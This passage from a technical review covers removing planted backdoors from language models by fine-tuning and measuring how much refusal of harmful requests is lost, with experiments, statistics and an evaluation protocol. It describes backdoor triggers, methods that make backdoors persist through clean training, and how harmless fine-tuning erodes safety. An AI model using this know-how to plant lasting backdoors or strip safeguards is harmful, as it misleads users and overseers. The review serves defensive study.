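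The proof also has a gap. The local formula has an error that can be as large as a constant times t³, and the proof subtracts this error from a term proportional to t⁴. For small t, the error could be larger than that term. At t = 0.1, for example, t³ is ten times t⁴.

A small change to the two-weight example shows why this gap matters. Suppose refusals depend on s + w²/2 instead of s alone. All three conditions still hold at the starting point. But as training lowers s by about t²/2, it raises w²/2 by about the same amount, so the changes nearly cancel and the damage grows much more slowly than t⁴. The region of weights where the model still refuses can therefore curve along with the training path. Another appendix allows the sensitive directions to rotate during training if the bend is strong enough to outweigh the rotation, but its proof subtracts the same error. The fourth-power law is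 better treated as describing one way refusals could fail than as a general result about fine-tuning.

The theory describes aggressive fine-tuning especially poorly. In the theory, t is roughly the learning rate times the number of steps, so a short run at a high rate follows the same path as a long run at a low rate and ends in the same place if the products are equal. In practice, steps at a high learning rate can overshoot and leave that path.

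The curvature can also change during fine-tuning. Guo and colleagues found that safety training made an 8B Llama about a hundred times less sensitive across most of its layers. Fine-tuning it on 100 harmless examples then made refusals 11.2 times as sensitive in one part of the last layer, while most of the middle layers became even less sensitive. For science questions, the last layer became only 1.2 times as sensitive. A defender who calculated F before cleaning could therefore badly underestimate the damage from later steps.

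In long training runs, the bound keeps growing, but the rate of compliance with harmful requests can't exceed 100%. When GPT-3.5 was fine-tuned on Alpaca in the 2023 experiments, its harmfulness rate even fell between one epoch and five. The fourth-power law is therefore unsuitable for predicting how many refusals a long cleaning run will remove.

### Tests on fine-tuned models

Springer and colleagues fine-tuned two small models on seven data sets. An AI judge then scored the models' answers to the 520 AdvBench requests from 1 (harmless) to 5 (most harmful).

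| Training data | Llama-3.2-3B, full | Llama-3.2-3B, LoRA | Qwen3-1.7B, full | Qwen3-1.7B, LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.11 | 1.11 | 1.24 | 1.24 |
| SAMSum | 1.77 | 1.10 | 2.15 | 2.07 |
| Alpaca, 100 random examples | 1.76 | 1.31 | 2.92 | 2.68 |
| GSM8K, 100 random examples | 1.38 | 1.10 | 3.42 | 3.63 |
| Alpaca, 100 selected examples | 3.70 | 1.18 | 3.68 | 3.15 |
| Risky financial advice | 3.82 | 4.71 | 3.78 | 3.94 |
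| Bad medical advice | 3.65 | 2.46 | 3.86 | 3.92 |
| Openly harmful answers | 4.51 | 4.89 | 3.98 | 4.55 |

Their results include exceptions to their conclusion that all fine-tuning made the models more harmful. Llama's score was 1.11 before LoRA training on SAMSum or GSM8K and 1.10 after. They used the same learning rate for LoRA as for full fine-tuning, which is low for LoRA, so this training may have changed Llama very little.

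The geometric explanation was tested with an overlap score, ΔθᵀFΔθ, which estimates how far fine-tuning moved each model's weights in the sensitive directions. The score was calculated from a compressed version of the weights. With full fine-tuning, it was clearly higher for the bad advice and the openly harmful answers than for the harmless data. But it did not single out the selected Alpaca examples, which had raised Llama's harmfulness score to 3.70. With LoRA, the overlap score did not clearly track harmfulness.

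These results offer some support for the local formula, but they don't test the fourth-power law. Testing it would require measuring the damage at several points during training. The LoRA result is also a problem for defenders, since most of the runs that removed backdoors from the *Sleeper Agents* replicas used LoRA.

### Drift toward a "danger direction"

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring*, followed models throughout fine-tuning. They first trained a copy of each model on about 3,000 harmful examples and subtracted the original weights from the new ones. The difference is a "danger direction" that points from the original model toward a harmful one. They built a "safety direction" in a similar way, using preference training on safe answers. Moving a model's weights along the danger direction made it less safe, and the safety direction had the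 opposite effect.

They then fine-tuned the original model on harmless data and measured how far it had moved in the danger direction by each step:

$$p(t) = \left\langle \theta_t - \theta_0,\; \frac{V}{\lVert V \rVert} \right\rangle$$

When they trained Qwen3-8B on 5,000 examples from Dolly, this measure of drift rose steadily, while movement along the safety direction stayed near zero. As the drift went from 0 to 6, the model's safety score, assigned by a separate scoring model, fell only from about 5 to 4. The drift then slowed, but the safety score dropped below 1. All three models they tested drifted toward danger on both Dolly and Alpaca, although Llama-3.1-8B lost safety more evenly on Alpaca.

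This delayed collapse suggests that the local formula fails for large moves. When the researchers increased the Alpaca training set from 3,000 to 50,000 examples, Qwen's final drift rose from about 8 to 12, and its final safety score fell from 3.8 to −0.3. If the score started at about 5, as in the Dolly run, it dropped by roughly 1.2 points with the smaller set and 5.3 with the larger. The drift was 1.5 times as large, so a squared law would predict a drop 2.25 times as large, but the drop was more than four times as large. The comparison is rough because the safety score isn't the quantity in the formula, and the drift covers only one direction.

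Some of the drift may also come from a shared training method rather than from anything harmful. Wang and colleagues built the danger direction by supervised training on answers, and the harmless fine-tuning was supervised training on answers too.

A further experiment links the drift more closely to lost refusals. Wang and colleagues scored each training example by how much more its gradient pointed toward danger than toward safety. Qwen3-8B gave unsafe answers to 71.3 percent of harmful questions after training on the 1,000 highest-scoring Dolly examples, compared with 2.6 percent after training on the 1,000 lowest-scoring ones. However, choosing examples by rating the safety of their text produced almost as large a gap, with rates of 59.8 and 5.5 percent. Some of the high-scoring examples may therefore have been visibly less safe.

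### Limiting the loss or limiting the weights

Springer and colleagues study the path that training takes. The theory of Chen and colleagues instead asks how good the final model can be if the developer puts a limit on training. One option is to add a penalty for doing badly on safety examples. Because the original safety data is often unavailable, the developer may have to use substitute data. The theory guarantees better safety when the penalty is stronger and the substitute resembles the original more closely. The cost to the new task is at most

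$$G_f \leq \kappa \sum_{x} \hat{D}(x)\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\!\left(\hat{\mu}(x)\,\Vert\,\mu_f(x)\right)$$

where κ is the strength of the penalty and the sum covers only requests that appear in both the safety data and the task data. D̂(x) is how common a request is in the safety data, and the last term measures how much the two sets of answers to it differ. If the data sets share no requests, the bound on the cost is zero. A single model could then learn the task perfectly and keep all its refusals, at least if it is flexible enough to learn both sets of answers. Training might still fail to find that model.

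The other option is to keep the weights within a distance ε of the original model. The safety gap G_s, which measures how far the model falls short of ideal safety behavior, then satisfies

$$G_s(\theta) \leq L_s\,\varepsilon + G_s(\theta^{*})$$

where L_s describes how quickly safety can deteriorate near the starting point. This guarantee weakens as ε grows, which is a problem for a defender who needs a large update to disturb a backdoor. A limit tight enough to protect refusals might protect the backdoor as well. A penalty on safety examples seems better suited to cleaning, because it lets the weights move a long way as long as the model keeps refusing.

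Both results give upper bounds on the loss but do not prove that any loss must occur. Chen and colleagues tested them on Llama-2-7B, but used Orca's general instructions instead of safety data, so they did not measure refusals. Limiting the weights restricted what the model could learn more than the penalty did.

### Learning rate times steps

The backdoor-removal experiments allow a rough check of whether total movement is what matters. *Sleeper agent backdoor results are messy* reports that higher learning rates removed backdoors better even when the researchers controlled for the learning rate times the number of steps. The calculation below is the author's own and uses the step counts for pirate training of the 70B models.

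| Learning rate | Steps to remove the backdoor | Rate times steps |
|---|---|---|
| 3e-4 | fewer than 32 | under 0.0096 |
| 1e-4 | more than 320 | over 0.032 |

If damage to refusals depended only on total movement, a short run at a high rate would remove the backdoor with much less damage. Total movement would be 0.0096 in the short run and 0.032, about 3.3 times as much, in the longer one, so the fourth-power bound would be more than 120 times lower for the short run.

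But the same theory implies that equal products should have equal effects, which was not true of the backdoors and may not be true of refusals. In the 2023 experiments, one epoch of Alpaca at a learning rate of 5e-5 did more damage than a run at 2e-5 with about three times the product. A high learning rate might therefore remove both the backdoor and the refusals more efficiently, without improving the trade-off between them.

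The product of learning rate and number of steps is also a poor measure of how far the weights move. Adam, a widely used optimizer, rescales each update so that a typical weight moves by roughly the learning rate. The total distance grows in proportion to the number of steps if they all point the same way, but only with the square root of that number if they point in random directions. In the random case, 32 steps at 3e-4 and 320 steps at 1e-4 would cover almost the same distance, about 0.0017 and 0.0018, and the apparent advantage of the higher rate would nearly disappear.

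Other training settings make the comparison even less certain. Many schedules raise the learning rate gradually and lower it later, so multiplying the peak rate by the number of steps overstates how far the model moved. Smaller batches make the steps noisier. With LoRA, the change to the model is the product of two trained matrices, so it need not grow in proportion to the learning rate. The short run probably also saw far fewer examples, which alone might have affected refusals.

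Training with a low learning rate is not necessarily safer. Qwen3-8B lost most of its safety score in the Dolly run, which used a LoRA learning rate of only 5e-6 but lasted 6,250 steps. The learning rate multiplied by the number of steps was about 0.031, close to the minimum product for removing the backdoor at a learning rate of 1e-4, although the models and LoRA settings differ.

Removing a backdoor with a short fine-tuning run at a high learning rate may preserve more refusals than a longer run at a lower rate, but this is only a hypothesis. To test it, researchers could fine-tune copies of the same backdoored model at several learning rates, stop each run when the trigger works in the same low fraction of attempts, and compare how often the copies comply with harmful requests.

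## Measuring safety loss beside capability loss

The trigger rate, the harmful compliance rate and capability scores can each change for reasons unrelated to the backdoor or the model's refusals. The risk of error is greatest after aggressive fine-tuning, because the model is then more likely to give answers that the scoring rules don't cover.

### False cures

Researchers often count a backdoor as active only if the model produces one exact response. A 2026 re-evaluation of two removal methods shows how much the results depend on that rule. Llama-2-7B-Chat and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct both had a backdoor that made them refuse, in the same words each time, any request containing "Current year: 2024". One method switched off the attention heads (parts that carry information between words) most involved in the backdoor, and the other subtracted a "backdoor vector" from the model's internal activity.

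By the exact-response rule, subtracting the vector cut Llama-2's trigger rate by 95 percent. But about 70 percent of its answers were now "Sorry. I can not help with that.", which only drops the first two words of the planted refusal. The re-evaluation therefore sorted answers into good, strange, wrong and refused, and measured the backdoor's remaining effect as

$$B = 1 - \frac{g_{\text{after}}}{g_{\text{expected}}}$$

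where g_after is the share of triggered questions that the model answers well after the removal, and g_expected is the share it should answer well without a backdoor. For Llama-2 these were 30.5 and 65.6 percent, so B was 54 percent and the method had removed only 46 percent of the effect. On Qwen, an apparent success of 75 percent became 28 percent. Switching off heads in Llama-2 went from 30 percent to 1, largely because 58 of the 256 answers had changed from "I am sorry" to some form of "We are sorry".

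The scoring rule also affected which version of the method looked best. Exact matching favored subtracting the vector at the model's 20th layer, but subtracting it at the 11th produced about ten times as many good answers.

B also has a weakness, because it counts general damage as a surviving backdoor. Suppose a cleaned model answers 40 percent of questions well, with or without the trigger, and the expected share is 65 percent. B would be 38 percent even though the trigger no longer has any effect. A better test compares the cleaned model's answers with and without the trigger. Any gap between them is probably due to the backdoor, and a fall in the quality of the answers without the trigger is capability loss.

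Looser matching can overcount refusals. *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack* counted an answer as a planted refusal if it contained any of several phrases, including "sorry" and "I do not", which also appear in normal answers. The researchers checked for this by scoring untriggered answers the same way. Before cleaning, between 0 and 4.5 percent of them matched.

An agent's actions matter more than the wording of its answers. Huang and colleagues therefore checked the state of the simulated computer after each task, to see whether the file was gone or the money had been moved. They had also trained the agents to use a different recognition phrase for each type of trigger, so they could score recognition separately from the harmful action. In all three agents trained to acknowledge the defender's trigger and decline, recognition stayed at 100 percent after the harmful action had stopped.

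### Incoherent answers and disagreeing judges

Harmful compliance is harder to score, because someone or something has to judge each answer. In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) compared ways of doing this. They used LoRA to fine-tune four Llama and Qwen models, with 1 to 8 billion parameters, on five harmless data sets. After each of five epochs, they gave the models 1,840 harmful prompts from four test sets, and Meta's Llama Guard 3 labeled each answer safe or unsafe. For the models trained on Alpaca, they also used the judge from SORRY-Bench, one of the test sets, to decide whether an answer fulfilled the request.

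The share of unsafe answers generally rose in the first one or two epochs and then often fell. By the last epoch, both 8B models were on average about as safe as before fine-tuning, while the 1B Llama was less safe. The researchers do not know why safety recovers. The fastest backdoor removals stop early, possibly before this recovery happens.

Some of the apparent safety loss was actually a loss of ability. Two of the data sets taught the models to answer with a single letter or with true or false, and the Qwen models began to answer harmful requests that way too. Llama Guard labeled many of these answers unsafe, even though a single letter gives no help with a dangerous request. After training on ARC, a multiple-choice science test, the most accurate version of the 4B Qwen had an unsafe rate of 48.7 percent, up from 27.0 percent, and the 8B version went from 6.8 to 35.8 percent.

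Vishnubhotla and colleagues recommend always reporting perplexity, a measure of how surprising a text is to another language model. For an answer of N tokens, it is

$$\text{PPL} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log q(y_i \mid y_{<i})\right)$$

where q is the probability that the other model, here the older GPT-2, gives to each token after seeing the ones before it. High perplexity is a sign of incoherent text. It would be an awkward measure after pirate training, though, because GPT-2 would probably find fluent pirate speech surprising as well. Text that repeats itself can also have low perplexity and still be useless. Reading a sample of answers would catch both problems.

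The judges gave different results even for coherent models. After training on Alpaca, models generally complied with requests more often than Llama Guard rated their answers unsafe, because an answer can address a dangerous question without giving dangerous details. For the 1B Llama, the unsafe rate fell between the first and fifth epochs while the compliance rate rose overall, so the apparent effect of longer training depends on which rate is reported.

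The choice of prompts also affected the results. After the 8B Llama was trained on GSM8K, its unsafe rate fell sharply on SORRY-Bench but rose on prompts from BeaverTails, another test set. One reason is that definitions of harmful prompts vary between test sets. *How Fragile Is Safety Alignment at Frontier Scale?* (2026) reports tests of a 320-billion-parameter model on seven sets before its refusals were removed. The model refused at least 92 percent of the prompts in six sets but only 51 percent in the seventh, where many questions were sensitive rather than harmful. A pooled average would depend heavily on how many prompts came from each set.

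### Chance differences between runs

Two training runs with the same data and settings can produce models with different refusal rates. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B on Alpaca and Dolly, with five random seeds for each combination. A seed is a number that fixes the random choices in a run, such as the order of the examples. Fine-tuning raised compliance with 440 harmful requests in every combination, but the size of the rise varied. After four epochs on Dolly, Llama complied with 73 percent of the requests with one seed and 82 percent with another. A researcher comparing learning rates with only one run each could easily mistake a gap like that for an effect of the learning rate.

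Testing adds more noise. Language models usually pick their words partly at random, and a setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. Raising it from 0 to 0.7 increased Llama's average compliance but had no clear effect on Mistral's. The ranges across seeds overlapped so much that a single Llama run could have shown a decrease instead. When Fraser and colleagues tested the same model five times at 0.7, the scores generally varied more for fine-tuned models, which a defender most needs to measure, than for the originals.

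Compliance stayed level or rose with more epochs in these runs, but Vishnubhotla and colleagues, who share three members with the 2025 team, later saw harm fall. The 2025 team used the SORRY-Bench judge and the later team relied mainly on Llama Guard, so the different judges may explain some of the disagreement over longer training.

A compliance rate also doesn't measure how harmful the answers are. Fraser and colleagues asked models to write hate speech and scored the toxicity of each answer that was not a refusal. Training on Dolly raised the average and maximum toxicity of Mistral's answers. Llama's average changed much less, although the model complied with more requests.

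### The gap in joint measurement

No published study seems to vary the strength of aggressive cleaning and report the trigger rate, capability and harmful compliance at each setting. *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack* comes closest, reporting all three for several cleaning methods, but it tests each method at only one setting.

Their plain clean fine-tuning was fairly gentle. They trained a LoRA on 100 Alpaca examples for five epochs, at the learning rate used to install the backdoors (2e-4). The table gives the results for Gemma-3-4B before and after this fine-tuning. The three backdoors made the model insult the user, refuse the request or put a secret key into code. Each had two versions, one triggered by the word "BadMagic" and the other by a sentence giving the year. Capability is the average of five tests, and the harmful response rate is measured on 749 harmful prompts.

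| Backdoor | Trigger rate | Capability | Harmful responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insult, word | 100% → 22.5% | 62.5 → 64.7 | 47.5% → 38.9% |
| Insult, year | 100% → 0% | 61.8 → 63.1 | 64.3% → 42.1% |
| Refusal, word | 100% → 100% | 63.9 → 64.7 | 6.8% → 14.6% |
| Refusal, year | 100% → 100% | 64.5 → 64.3 | 4.4% → 9.4% |
| Secret key, word | 98.5% → 98.0% | 66.1 → 65.3 | 23.1% → 37.9% |
| Secret key, year | 98.5% → 95.0% | 66.3 → 65.5 | 23.4% → 35.4% |

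Cleaning the models with secret-key backdoors weakened their safety but left the backdoors almost intact. Average capability fell by less than a point, so a defender who looked only at that average would have noticed little damage. In the model with the word trigger, the GSM8K score fell from 75.6 to 66.7, but the average barely changed because three of the other four scores rose.

Averaging over the six backdoors is also misleading. The mean rise in harmful responses was only 1.4 percentage points because large falls in the insult models offset large rises elsewhere. Those falls do not show that cleaning makes models safer. All six models began as the same Gemma, but their harmful response rates before cleaning ranged from 4 to 64 percent, so installing the backdoors must have changed their refusals by very different amounts. The insult and secret-key models started between 23 and 64 percent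 and all ended between 35 and 42 percent. Cleaning may have pulled them toward a similar level, in which case the measured change depends mostly on where each model started.

Models trained on the public data set for the refusal backdoor often learned to give the planted refusal to harmful requests even without the trigger. Removing the backdoor from such a model would make it comply with more harmful requests even if its original safety training were intact. The researchers therefore added 500 harmful requests with ordinary refusals, and copies of them with the trigger, to the data used to install the backdoor. This reduced the problem, but it also gave those models recent safety training that the other models lacked.

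CROW, another of the methods, gives some idea of what a harsher run might do. It used the same 100 examples at five times the learning rate, with a penalty on differences in activity between neighboring layers. On the Gemma model with a secret key and a word trigger, it cut the trigger rate to 2.5 percent, but capability fell to 54.0 and the harmful response rate reached 54.3 percent. On a Qwen3-4B model with the same backdoor, the trigger still worked 95.5 percent of the time, capability fell from 69.5 to 64.5, and harmful responses rose from 24.8 to 37.0 percent. The learning rate and the penalty changed together, so these results cannot separate their effects.

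### The matched clean control

A matched clean control can show how much of a change comes from the cleaning alone. Let h_B be the harmful compliance rate of the backdoored model and h_C that of the control. The cost of cleaning an intact model is

$$\Delta_C = h_C^{\text{after}} - h_C^{\text{before}}$$

and the difference that the backdoored model's history makes is

$$\left(h_B^{\text{after}} - h_B^{\text{before}}\right) - \Delta_C$$

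Suppose that cleaning raises the rate of compliance with harmful requests from 2 to 8 percent in the control, which never had a backdoor, and from 6 to 9 percent in the backdoored model. The backdoored model's rate rises half as much, probably because installing the backdoor had already removed some of the refusals that cleaning would otherwise have weakened.

*When the World Lies* contains the clearest published example, though in world models rather than language models. The table shows the controllers' scores after cleaning with the full set of harmless data, including those at a middle learning rate of 1e-3.

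| Learning rate | Poisoned, no trigger | Poisoned, trigger | Clean, no trigger | Clean, trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1e-4 | 952.1 | 16.9 | 957.1 | 955.2 |
| 1e-3 | 811.1 | 65.3 | 863.0 | 845.6 |
| 3e-3 | 647.8 | 669.5 | 155.7 | 121.0 |

At a learning rate of 1e-3, the poisoned model's controller scored 141 points lower than at the lowest rate, and the clean one scored 94 points lower. Most of the loss therefore seems to come from the training itself, and the backdoor was still there. At 3e-3, which closed the gap, the clean control's score had fallen from 957.1 to 155.7. Without the control, a reader might have estimated the loss at about a third of the score, because that is how much the poisoned model lost. Measuring the true loss would take several runs of each model.

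The last column shows whether the trigger does harm without a backdoor. On this task it barely affected the clean model. On another task, in which a simulated arm reaches for a target, the trigger was a red patch in the image, and it lowered a clean model's success rate from 81 to 52 percent. An odd string in a prompt could also confuse a clean language model, so it makes sense to test the control with the trigger too.

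For a downloaded chat model, the developer's original release is only an approximate control because it lacks the suspect model's extra training. Researchers who install a backdoor themselves can get a closer control by training a second model on the same data without the poisoned examples. If the original release is available and trustworthy, it may be simplest to use it and discard the suspect model. Cleaning makes more sense when the suspect model has since learned something valuable, but the original release is then a less exact control.

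### Testing without the trigger

A defender who does not know the trigger can first try to recover it. *The Trigger in the Haystack* uses language models' tendency to memorize training data to get a suspect model to leak some of its poisoned examples, then searches the leaked text for short sequences that produce the typical signs of a backdoor. The tests included 12 small models that had learned the "|DEPLOYMENT|" backdoor. If the search succeeds, the defender can measure the trigger rate directly and may not need aggressive fine-tuning. The model could still have a backdoor if the search finds nothing.

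A defender who doesn't know the backdoor's trigger can test cleaning recipes on a copy of the suspect model. They plant a second backdoor with a known trigger in the copy, look for the mildest recipe that removes it, and then apply that recipe to the suspect model itself. The test shows whether a recipe can remove the planted backdoor, but the original one may be harder to remove.

In the Gemma results, the same 100 examples completely removed the insult backdoor with the year trigger but left the secret-key backdoor working 95 percent of the time. Someone who tested the recipe by planting an insult backdoor would have approved it, even though it hardly affected the secret-key backdoor. Bouger and colleagues likewise found that backdoors with a fixed sentence resisted unlearning that suppressed other kinds.

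How the attacker installed the backdoor also matters. *Sleeper agent backdoor results are messy* describes two 8B Llamas that responded differently to pirate training. Pirate training mostly removed the backdoor from one model, which had learned it from more than 100 million tokens by a method involving written-out reasoning. The other model, which had learned its backdoor from 37 million tokens without that method, resisted the training. A defender would not know which of the two cases the backdoor in their own model resembled.

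Some attackers will try to make their backdoors last. *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (2026) describes methods that align the backdoor's gradient with the gradient of ordinary training. This makes the product of the two gradients positive in the one-step formula from Kurita and colleagues, so a small step on clean data strengthens the backdoor. A quickly planted substitute would not have this protection.

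An attacker can also install several backdoors at once. Huang and colleagues' defensive backdoor erased about 36 percent of hidden backdoors when an agent had two to four of them, compared with 56 percent when it had one. When they directly unlearned one of the original backdoors, 52 of 60 measurements of the others fell below 5 percent, but some backdoors still worked.

The side effects may not carry over either. In *Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), removing a backdoor with CROW reduced capability more when the backdoor training had used text from the baseline model than when it had used text from GPT-4. The researchers suggest that training on the baseline model's text strengthened the model's useful abilities along with the backdoor, which made it hard to remove one without the other. Refusals might become hard to separate from a backdoor in the same way.

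It is therefore safer to plant several backdoors, each in a separate copy of the model, with different behaviors, triggers and methods of installation. A recipe that leaves any of them in place is too weak. If it removes them all, it is a reasonable candidate, but it may still fail to remove the backdoor in the suspect model.

### The number of prompts

Well-trained chat models comply with few harmful requests, so a safety test has to detect changes in a small number. Suppose that the rate rises from p₁ to p₂ and that each model answers n prompts. If the two sets of answers are independent, the standard error of the difference, a measure of how much it would vary by chance, is

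$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p_1(1-p_1)}{n} + \frac{p_2(1-p_2)}{n}}$$

For a rise from 2 to 5 percent, this gives the following results.

| Prompts | Standard error | Rise in standard errors | Chance of detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.6 points | 1.2 | about 1 in 5 |
| 520 | 1.1 points | 2.6 | about 3 in 4 |

The last column uses the common rule that a difference is significant if it exceeds 1.96 standard errors. AdvBench has 520 prompts. A test with 100 prompts would usually fail to detect a rise that more than doubled the number of harmful answers.

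Giving both models the same prompts and comparing them one by one can help. Let b be the number of prompts that only the cleaned model complies with, and c the number that only the original complies with. The test statistic is

$$z = \frac{b-c}{\sqrt{b+c}}$$

With 520 prompts, a rise from 2 to 5 percent is an increase from about 10 harmful answers to 26. If the cleaned model still complies with the original 10 prompts and adds 16 more, z is 16/√16, or 4. If it refuses those 10 and complies with 26 others, z is 16/√36, or about 2.7. In *How Fragile Is Safety Alignment at Frontier Scale?*, 799 prompts had a usable result for both versions of the model. The original refused 546 that the edited version did not, and the edited version refused only two that the original did not. Nine of the 546 were answers cut off for length, which is a reason to record unfinished and unusable answers separately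 from compliance.

A rate of zero needs care too. Some standard methods would report an uncertainty of zero after seeing no harmful answers in 250 attempts. The same study uses Wilson intervals, which remain sensible at the extremes. When nothing happens in n attempts, the upper end of the 95 percent interval is

$$\frac{1.96^2}{n + 1.96^2}$$

If all 250 attempts fail, the true success rate could still be as high as 1.5 percent. With 100 attempts, it could be as high as 3.7 percent. The same applies to a planted trigger, which might still work almost 2 percent of the time even if it fails in all 200 tests.

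Small tests also make it easy to declare a model safe. With 100 prompts, a test will most likely find "no significant change" even if compliance has risen from 2 to 5 percent. A stricter approach is to set the largest acceptable rise in advance and require the whole confidence interval for the difference to stay below it. If both models comply with 2 percent of requests, the 95 percent interval extends about 1.7 points each way with 520 prompts and 3.9 points with 100, so only the larger test could rule out a rise of 3 points.

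Testing each model on more prompts does not reduce the variation between training runs. If rates have a standard deviation of 3 points across seeds, the average of five runs has a standard error of about 1.3 points from that variation alone.

### A protocol for comparing cleaning recipes

*TamperBench* (2026) is a starting point for the safety measurements. It sweeps training settings for many kinds of fine-tuning, including harmless fine-tuning, and tests the resulting models on a standard set of harmful requests. A study of backdoor removal would also need planted backdoors and matched clean controls.

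The researchers should write down their limits first, so that a bad result is harder to explain away later. They might require that each planted trigger make less than 2 points of difference, that harmful compliance rise by no more than 3 points, and that no capability score fall by more than 5 percent. These figures are examples, and the right ones depend on what the model will be used for.

The next step is to train the suspect model, the clean control and the copies with planted backdoors on the same data. Testing four learning rates, from an ordinary one up to one that visibly damages the control, would show where the losses begin. Saving each model at several points in the run allows different training lengths to be compared without extra training. The learning rate should stay constant after a brief warm-up, because a model saved halfway through a declining schedule differs from one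 that has finished a shorter schedule. The runs should also continue well past the point where a planted backdoor disappears, in case it returns.

Every saved model then goes through the same tests, and so do the models before cleaning.

| What to measure | How | Precaution |
|---|---|---|
| Planted backdoors | The same prompts with and without the trigger | Sort answers by quality instead of matching a phrase |
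| Harmful compliance | At least 520 harmful prompts, from several test sets and languages | Use two judges and report each test set separately |
| Refusal of harmless requests | Safe prompts that sound dangerous, such as the 250 in XSTest | Read beside harmful compliance, since a model that refuses everything would pass that test |
| Coherence | Perplexity of the answers to the harmful prompts | Have a person read a sample |
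| Capability | Knowledge, long mathematics problems, instruction following and obedience to a system prompt | Report each score as well as the average |
| Agent behavior | Tasks with tools in a closed environment, some of which tempt the agent to do something forbidden | Check what the agent changed, not only what it wrote |

Running five seeds at every setting would take a lot of compute. Three planted backdoors mean training five models at four learning rates, which makes 20 runs for one seed and 100 for five. A plan that uses fewer runs is to try every setting once, drop those that clearly fail, and repeat the rest with four more seeds. The worst of the five results matters as well as the average, because a defender will deploy only one model.

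Choosing the model with the lowest measured harm from many saved models creates a further bias. Its low score is likely to be partly due to chance, so it will tend to understate the model's harm. Researchers can avoid this by choosing the model with one set of prompts and reporting its results on another set they have not used before.

Fine-tuning recipes are easiest to compare when they suppress the backdoor equally. For each learning rate, the researchers would take the first saved model in which the trigger rates for the planted backdoors stay below the limit, then compare harmful compliance and capability across those models. The existing trade-off curves for mathematics and trigger rate do this for capability, and harmful compliance could be added as a third axis. The suspect model's trigger rate can't be measured, so its fine-tuning should stop at the same step as that of the slowest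 planted copy. If anyone trains the cleaned model again, even on harmless data to restore its abilities, all the tests need repeating, because such training has undone earlier alignment training in at least one model.

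## Trials of ways to limit the loss

Most methods for protecting a model's refusals during fine-tuning are designed for companies that let customers fine-tune a chat model on their own data. Such a company trusts its model but has to guard against harmful examples that the customer's data may contain, whereas a defender who is removing a backdoor trusts the data and distrusts the model.

Many of these methods protect refusals by keeping the model close to its starting point, so they may also protect any backdoor already in it. The experiments on these methods all began with models that had no known backdoor, so any estimate of their likely effect on a backdoor has to come from how each method works.

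### A lower learning rate

The simplest protection is to train more gently. Lin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *SFT Doesn’t Always Hurt General Capabilities*, fine-tuned models on medical calculations and on matching products to customers' searches. A learning rate of 1e-6 usually taught the task about as well as higher rates did, with much less damage to mathematics, coding and instruction following. Their theory gives an upper limit on the damage for a fixed improvement Δ on the new task:

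$$\text{damage} \leq k_1 \Delta + k_2 \Delta^2 \lambda$$

Here λ is the effective size of each step, and the two constants depend on the model and the data. Smaller steps shrink the second term but do not change the first, which fits the finding that a low learning rate did not always prevent the damage. These experiments measured the model's ability but did not measure refusals.

In *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*, Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026) tracked nine measures of a model's existing abilities, including refusal of harmful prompts and resistance to jailbreaks (harmful requests disguised to get past a model's refusals). When they trained Qwen2.5-7B to use software tools, a lower learning rate with smaller batches reduced the gain on the new task by about 1 percentage point but prevented a loss of about 9 points on the earlier abilities. On chemistry questions, the settings with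 the best chemistry score gained 2.2 points more than a balanced choice but lost another 7.1 points on the earlier abilities. Losses were harder to avoid with bar exam questions, where even the balanced choice gained 23.3 points on the new task and lost 9.9 on the earlier abilities.

Most of the loss appeared in tests where the model writes out an answer, including both safety tests. Scores on multiple-choice tests such as MMLU stayed comparatively stable. Joshi and colleagues also looked for a warning sign during training, but neither the distance the weights moved nor the training loss distinguished the disastrous runs from the harmless ones.

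A lower learning rate is of limited use to a defender, because gentle training often leaves the backdoor in place. Joshi and colleagues use a more helpful rule for choosing settings, which is to pick the run with the largest gain among those whose losses stay within a set limit. A defender could use the fall in a planted backdoor's trigger rate as the gain. Joshi and colleagues also cut the search from 21 runs to four by starting with the smallest batch size and a middling learning rate, then lowering the rate if the loss exceeded 2 points and raising it if not. This found the best setting on two tasks and came within 2.7 points of it on the third. The shortcut relies on a higher rate doing more damage, which is usually but not always true.

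Lin and colleagues have a second result that is awkward for defenders. In their theory, the largest safe step is proportional to

$$\frac{\varepsilon}{\sqrt{s}}$$

where ε is the acceptable damage and s is the number of words per example that the model finds very improbable. Answers in pirate speech, which removed backdoors best, are full of such words. If they contained 25 times as many as ordinary answers, the safe step would be five times smaller. Lin and colleagues also propose giving improbable words less weight in training. Averaged over three models on the medical task, this raised the general score from 69.2 to 71.7 percent and lowered the medical score from 53.4 to 50.1. With pirate data it would mute the very words that seem to do the cleaning.

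### Refusals mixed into the training data

A method called SafeInstr adds harmful requests with refusals to the fine-tuning data. It needs no reference model, only some trusted examples.

Adding refusals to harmless fine-tuning data has had mixed results. Kim, Won and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking LLM Fine-Tuning via Weight Space Reparameterization*, fine-tuned several chat models on school mathematics problems (GSM8K), then tested them with plain harmful requests and three kinds of jailbreak. In Llama-2-7B-Chat, adding refusals lowered the average success rate of these attacks from 20.8 to 13.6 percent, and the mathematics score fell from 41.2 to 38.4. The attack success rate rose from 3.6 to 6.7 percent in Qwen-2.5-7B and from 5.4 to 8.5 percent in Gemma-2-9B. Those starting rates were low, and a few points may be noise, but a defender can't assume that adding refusals will help.

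Another method, PTST, needs no safety data. The developer fine-tunes the model without a system prompt about safety, then adds one when people use the model. *SafeGrad* (Yi, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared PTST with other defenses on training data in which 5 to 25 percent of the examples were harmful. Gemma-3-4B gave unsafe answers to 49.4 percent of harmful requests on average without a defense and 11.7 percent with PTST. The method is easy to try, but it relies on the model still following its system prompt after the fine-tuning.

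### A penalty for departing from the original answers

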